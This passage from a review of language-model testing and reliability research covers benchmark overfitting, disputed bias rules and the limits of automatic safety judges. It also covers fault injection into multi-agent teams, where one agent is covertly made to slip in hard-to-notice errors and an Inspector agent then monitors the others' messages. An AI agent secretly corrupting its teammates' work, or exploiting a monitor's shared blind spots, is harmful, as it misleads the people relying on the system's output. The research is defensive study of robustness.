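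ChatGPT's gain of eight answers on LogiQA could easily be chance, though Wan and colleagues took it as a sign that the training generalises. It seems more likely that ChatGPT had mostly learned how to answer LogicAsker's questions. The code is public, so any developer could train a model in the same way, on purpose or not, and get a nearly perfect score on LogicAsker without making the model much better at reasoning elsewhere. Using newly generated questions would not prevent this, because they only protect against memorised answers.

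Wang reports a similar jump for FactChecker. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.5% after training that included 900 questions it had got wrong. Wang measured this on a random sample of 900 questions, but doesn't say whether the sample excluded the training questions.

### What counts as a failure

A tester needs to know what a program was supposed to do before calling its answer a failure. People agree on what a country's capital is and on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have no agreed specification for bias or toxicity. One can object that a test for bias or toxicity only measures how far a model departs from the testers' own opinions.

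Wang concedes part of this in the thesis, writing that it is "not easy to set a standard" for a good language model. Wang replies that everyone at least agrees that a good model should not be incorrect, toxic or biased. People do agree on that aim, but a test needs a rule for judging each answer, and they can disagree about the rule. For example, BiasAsker's groups include old and young people, and its properties include health. A chatbot that says young people are generally healthier than old people is stating a fact, but BiasAsker counts the answer as bias. The two co-authors labelled the replies by BiasAsker's own criteria, so their check shows that the program applies the rule accurately but not that the rule is right.

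The thesis contains two contrasting rules. BiasAsker penalises a chatbot whose answers change with the social group in the question. XCulturalBench, a set of questions about topics such as holidays, songs and values, penalises a chatbot for not adapting its answers enough to the language of the question. Someone who asks in Chinese about public holidays, for example, should not get a list of American ones. Both rules are reasonable, but neither follows from the general aim of avoiding bias, so the testers had to decide when people should get the same answer.

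Automatic judges also make mistakes about safety. Wang's XSafety benchmark covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages and uses ChatGPT to decide whether a reply is unsafe. Human reviewers checked 100 replies on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had disagreed, and considered 88 of them safe. GPT-4 had wrongly called 70 of the 100 unsafe. Wang lists the reliance on ChatGPT as a limitation that could affect the findings, and warns that FactChecker and LogicAsker may raise false alarms and miss errors.

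Metamorphic testing avoids some of the difficulty. MTTM starts only from messages that the filter has already flagged, so the testers don't need to define toxicity. They only need to agree that the rewritten message means the same as the original, which is much easier. However, a filter that detects too few kinds of toxicity can still pass every test if it detects those kinds consistently.

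## Fault tolerance and failure rates in systems built on language models, from 2024

### One faulty agent in a team

FactChecker, LogicAsker and BiasAsker test one model at a time. Many newer systems consist of several agents, which are copies of a language model that have different roles and send each other messages. For example, one agent might write a program and another test it. Lyu's early research was about how to keep a system working when one of its parts is wrong, and the same problem arises in these systems.

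Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, used fault injection, which means deliberately putting faults into a system to see how it copes. Jen-tse Huang had also led the work on AEON, and Lyu is again a co-author. They grouped six existing systems of two to five agents by how messages travel. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat system, the agents talk back and forth as equals. In a hierarchical system, one agent directs or judges others, who also talk among themselves.

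The systems worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. The researchers made one agent at a time faulty, without warning the others, using two methods. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but adds mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject alters the agent's outgoing messages instead of its instructions, so the researchers can set how many messages contain errors and how many lines of each are wrong. By default it changes a fifth of the lines in every message.

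With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as the underlying models, scores fell on average by 5.5 points out of 100 in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. The paper's abstract gives these as percentages, but the systems scored only about 61 without faults, so the relative losses are about 9%, 17% and 39%. Programming scores fell most, by 22.6 points, and translation scores least, by 4.7. Making more messages faulty lowered scores more than putting more errors into each one, partly because a message full of errors is easier to spot. Sometimes an injected error raised the score, because another agent asked for a correction and the reply also fixed an older mistake.

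Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did best because the agent at the top receives several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. This resembles N-version programming, with a judge in place of the voter, although they don't make that comparison and cite nothing from the N-version literature. Their programming results with GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. When AutoInject changed 60% of the lines in every message, the two hierarchical systems solved 47% and 38% of the problems, while the other four solved between 7% and 18%. In a linear system only one agent writes the code, so there is no second version to use if that code is wrong.

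It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the hierarchy rather than from spare answers. Each structure has only two systems, and on three of the four tasks the linear and flat groups have just one. In an extra test on 50 arithmetic questions, four agents with a leader lost 6 and 8 points under the two methods, and four agents that all exchanged answers lost 8 and 12. The two groups therefore differed by one question under the first method and two under the second.

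A judge is also less dependable than a voter, which compares outputs by a fixed rule, because the judge is another language model and can make mistakes. In the main experiments, the faulty agent was never the one that gave the final answer. The fault did more harm when the researchers moved it to an agent that instructs others. MetaGPT, a linear system, scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

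The researchers tried two remedies. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions to let it question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. According to the abstract, the remedies recovered "up to 96.4%" of errors. That figure is the share of lost score regained in the best single result, which came from a three-agent linear system called Self-collaboration. The system solved 125 of 164 programming problems without faults and 71 when AutoTransform had made one agent faulty. With both remedies it solved 123, regaining 52 of the 54 lost problems. Under AutoInject it regained 54 of 58.

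This is an impressive recovery, but the Inspector and all the other agents were free of injected faults. The experiment therefore resembles the easiest case for N-version programming, in which one version fails and the rest are right. In ordinary use, agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and then none of them is likely to flag it. Self-collaboration had one safeguard that avoids this problem, a compiler that checked its code. Injected syntax errors lowered its score by less than one point, but errors in the meaning of the code, which a compiler cannot detect, lowered it by 35 points.

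An appendix reports some of the same tests on newer models, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini. The hierarchical systems again lost the least. With Llama and AutoTransform, they lost 9 points, compared with 38 for flat systems and 62 for linear ones. Developers have since replaced these models too, so the ranking is more useful than the exact losses.

### Shared mistakes between models

One possible way to avoid shared mistakes is to use different models, much as N-version programming used different teams. Several groups have tested this, with discouraging results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had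 more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. An Inspector could miss errors for the same reason.

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models can agree on them more often than random choice would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used a stricter baseline, estimated for each question from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how similarly each pair wrote by how much space was saved when their answers were compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers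 was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write differently may therefore reduce shared errors, but doesn't eliminate them.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar trade-off among models that judge which of two answers is better. On a standard data set, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07. But panels that mixed the two kinds were not always the most accurate, presumably because the open-weight judges made more mistakes.

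Shared errors can severely reduce the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a developer may not know beforehand which model is best. A fairer comparison is with 15 models whose errors are independent. If each were right only 75% of the time, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

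Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. This share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference. The programs failed together most on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed.

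In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents. They gave the original anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. As in 1986, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The 48 that passed then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

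Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice. The gain is less impressive than it looks because one program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the single-version average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures.

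The published counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Any trio with at least two of those 18 programs gets all 419 inputs wrong, and this alone adds up to an average of 131 failures across all possible trios. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been about 0.3. Voting made failures only three times rarer here, compared with well over ten times in the 1986 experiment. Coding agents have removed most of the cost of producing extra versions, but the versions still share mistakes.

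### Crashes and wrong answers

A language model can also fail because the software around it stops. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues, with Lyu as last author, studied 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on GitHub. These users ran or adapted the models on their own computers. Two researchers classified each report independently, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

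In 61.1% of the reports the program crashed, and in 2.7% it hung. Another 33.9% concerned incorrect output or behaviour, such as endless repetition, and the remaining 2% or so concerned poor performance. The most common causes were faults in the computing environment, such as incompatible software versions (45.7%), and configuration mistakes by users (25.4%). Crashes were mostly a sign of problems in the surrounding software and hardware, while incorrect output was often a sign of problems in the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes.

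Yu and colleagues conclude that a lack of basic stability, rather than the ability of the models, holds users back. Reports on GitHub can't establish this. A crash is obvious and gives the user a reason to ask for help, but a user may not notice a false answer or may not think of it as a bug. Nobody counted the successful runs either, so the reports can't be used to calculate how often the systems fail.

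Crashes and wrong answers also need different methods, because a service can give wrong answers without ever crashing. A program can detect a crash without knowing the right answer, so engineers can count crashes automatically and trace them through logs. Lyu's group has long worked on this for cloud services, and ARISE Lab lists several papers that extend it to language models. *L4* (2025) is about diagnosing failed training runs from their logs, and *LLMGuard* (2026) is about using several agents to diagnose faults in services that run language models. The group also published *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2026). Of the group's recent work, this research is the closest to traditional dependability engineering.

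### Failure rates in use

AEON, MTTM, BiasAsker and LogicAsker all produce error-finding rates, meaning the share of generated tests on which a system is judged to fail. None of them estimates reliability in the sense of Lyu's earlier work, and the two can be very different. Suppose 40% of generated tests fail, inputs like them make up 0.5% of what users type, and the model fails on 0.1% of everything else. The share of requests that fail is then

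0.005 × 0.4 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. If failures are independent, a user has a 74% chance of getting through 100 requests without one. For a user who types the difficult inputs ten times as often, 2.1% of requests fail and the chance drops to 12%, even though the model and the tests are the same.

Zhao's central point in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) is that reliability depends on the user. The paper cites Lyu's handbook among the works it builds on. Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability, and cites Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of them prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

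Tests that look for faults can still help to estimate reliability if the tester knows how common each kind of input is in the tests and in use, and weights the results accordingly, as in the example above. This doesn't work for kinds of input that nobody tested. LogicAsker and BiasAsker also don't have an operational profile, which is needed to know how common each kind is in use.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the classical definition of reliability directly, replacing the stated time with a stated number of future tasks. Their method estimates a success rate for each kind of task, partly from results on related tasks, and weights the rates by the operational profile. It starts from a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so it produces a range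 of estimates.

Their results show how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in one reading test and 55.2% in another. If a tenth of a user's tasks resemble the harder test, about 87% of tasks succeed, and the chance of ten successes in a row is 26%. If nine tenths do, those figures fall to 59% and 0.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored about 90% and 84% on the same tests, the same change in tasks lowers the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

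These mixes of tasks were hypothetical. In their main analysis, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted the tasks by the size of the benchmark data sets, which they warn is no substitute for a profile of real use. Such a profile would have to be very detailed, covering how people format their prompts as well as the topics they ask about. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points.

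The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, but in a long conversation an early mistake can lead to later ones. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) modeled a conversation as moving between hidden states, each with its own success rates, and inferred the states from the sequence of successes and failures. They found that ignoring such dependence may make estimates overconfident. For example, 2,000 answers from 200 conversations of ten carry about as much information as 714 independent answers if outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2.

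Even with a good profile and independent tasks, establishing a low failure rate takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests, a tester needs about 3,000 representative requests in a row without a failure. A person or a program also has to judge every answer. If an automatic judge wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, it will report about 30 failures in those 3,000 even if the model made no mistakes. This is a serious obstacle because the automatic checks in Wang's thesis often had error rates above 1%.

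Developers also keep changing their models, and each change to a model, its instructions or its filters can make earlier reliability evidence out of date. Zhao would tie every reliability claim to one version and state in advance which changes require a new assessment. Neither Zhao nor the two statistical studies fits a reliability growth model to a language model. Unlike repairing a single fault, retraining a language model can change its answers to many inputs at once and cause new failures, so there may be no steady improvement for a growth model to fit.

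Hostile users are harder still to deal with, because they choose their inputs according to what works. If a moderation filter were repaired to catch the disguises that the MTTM researchers counted, senders would probably switch to others, and the repair would thus change the filter's operational profile. Zhao accepts that a reliability estimate cannot cover attackers who adapt, and leaves them to a separate security analysis of the worst case instead of the average.
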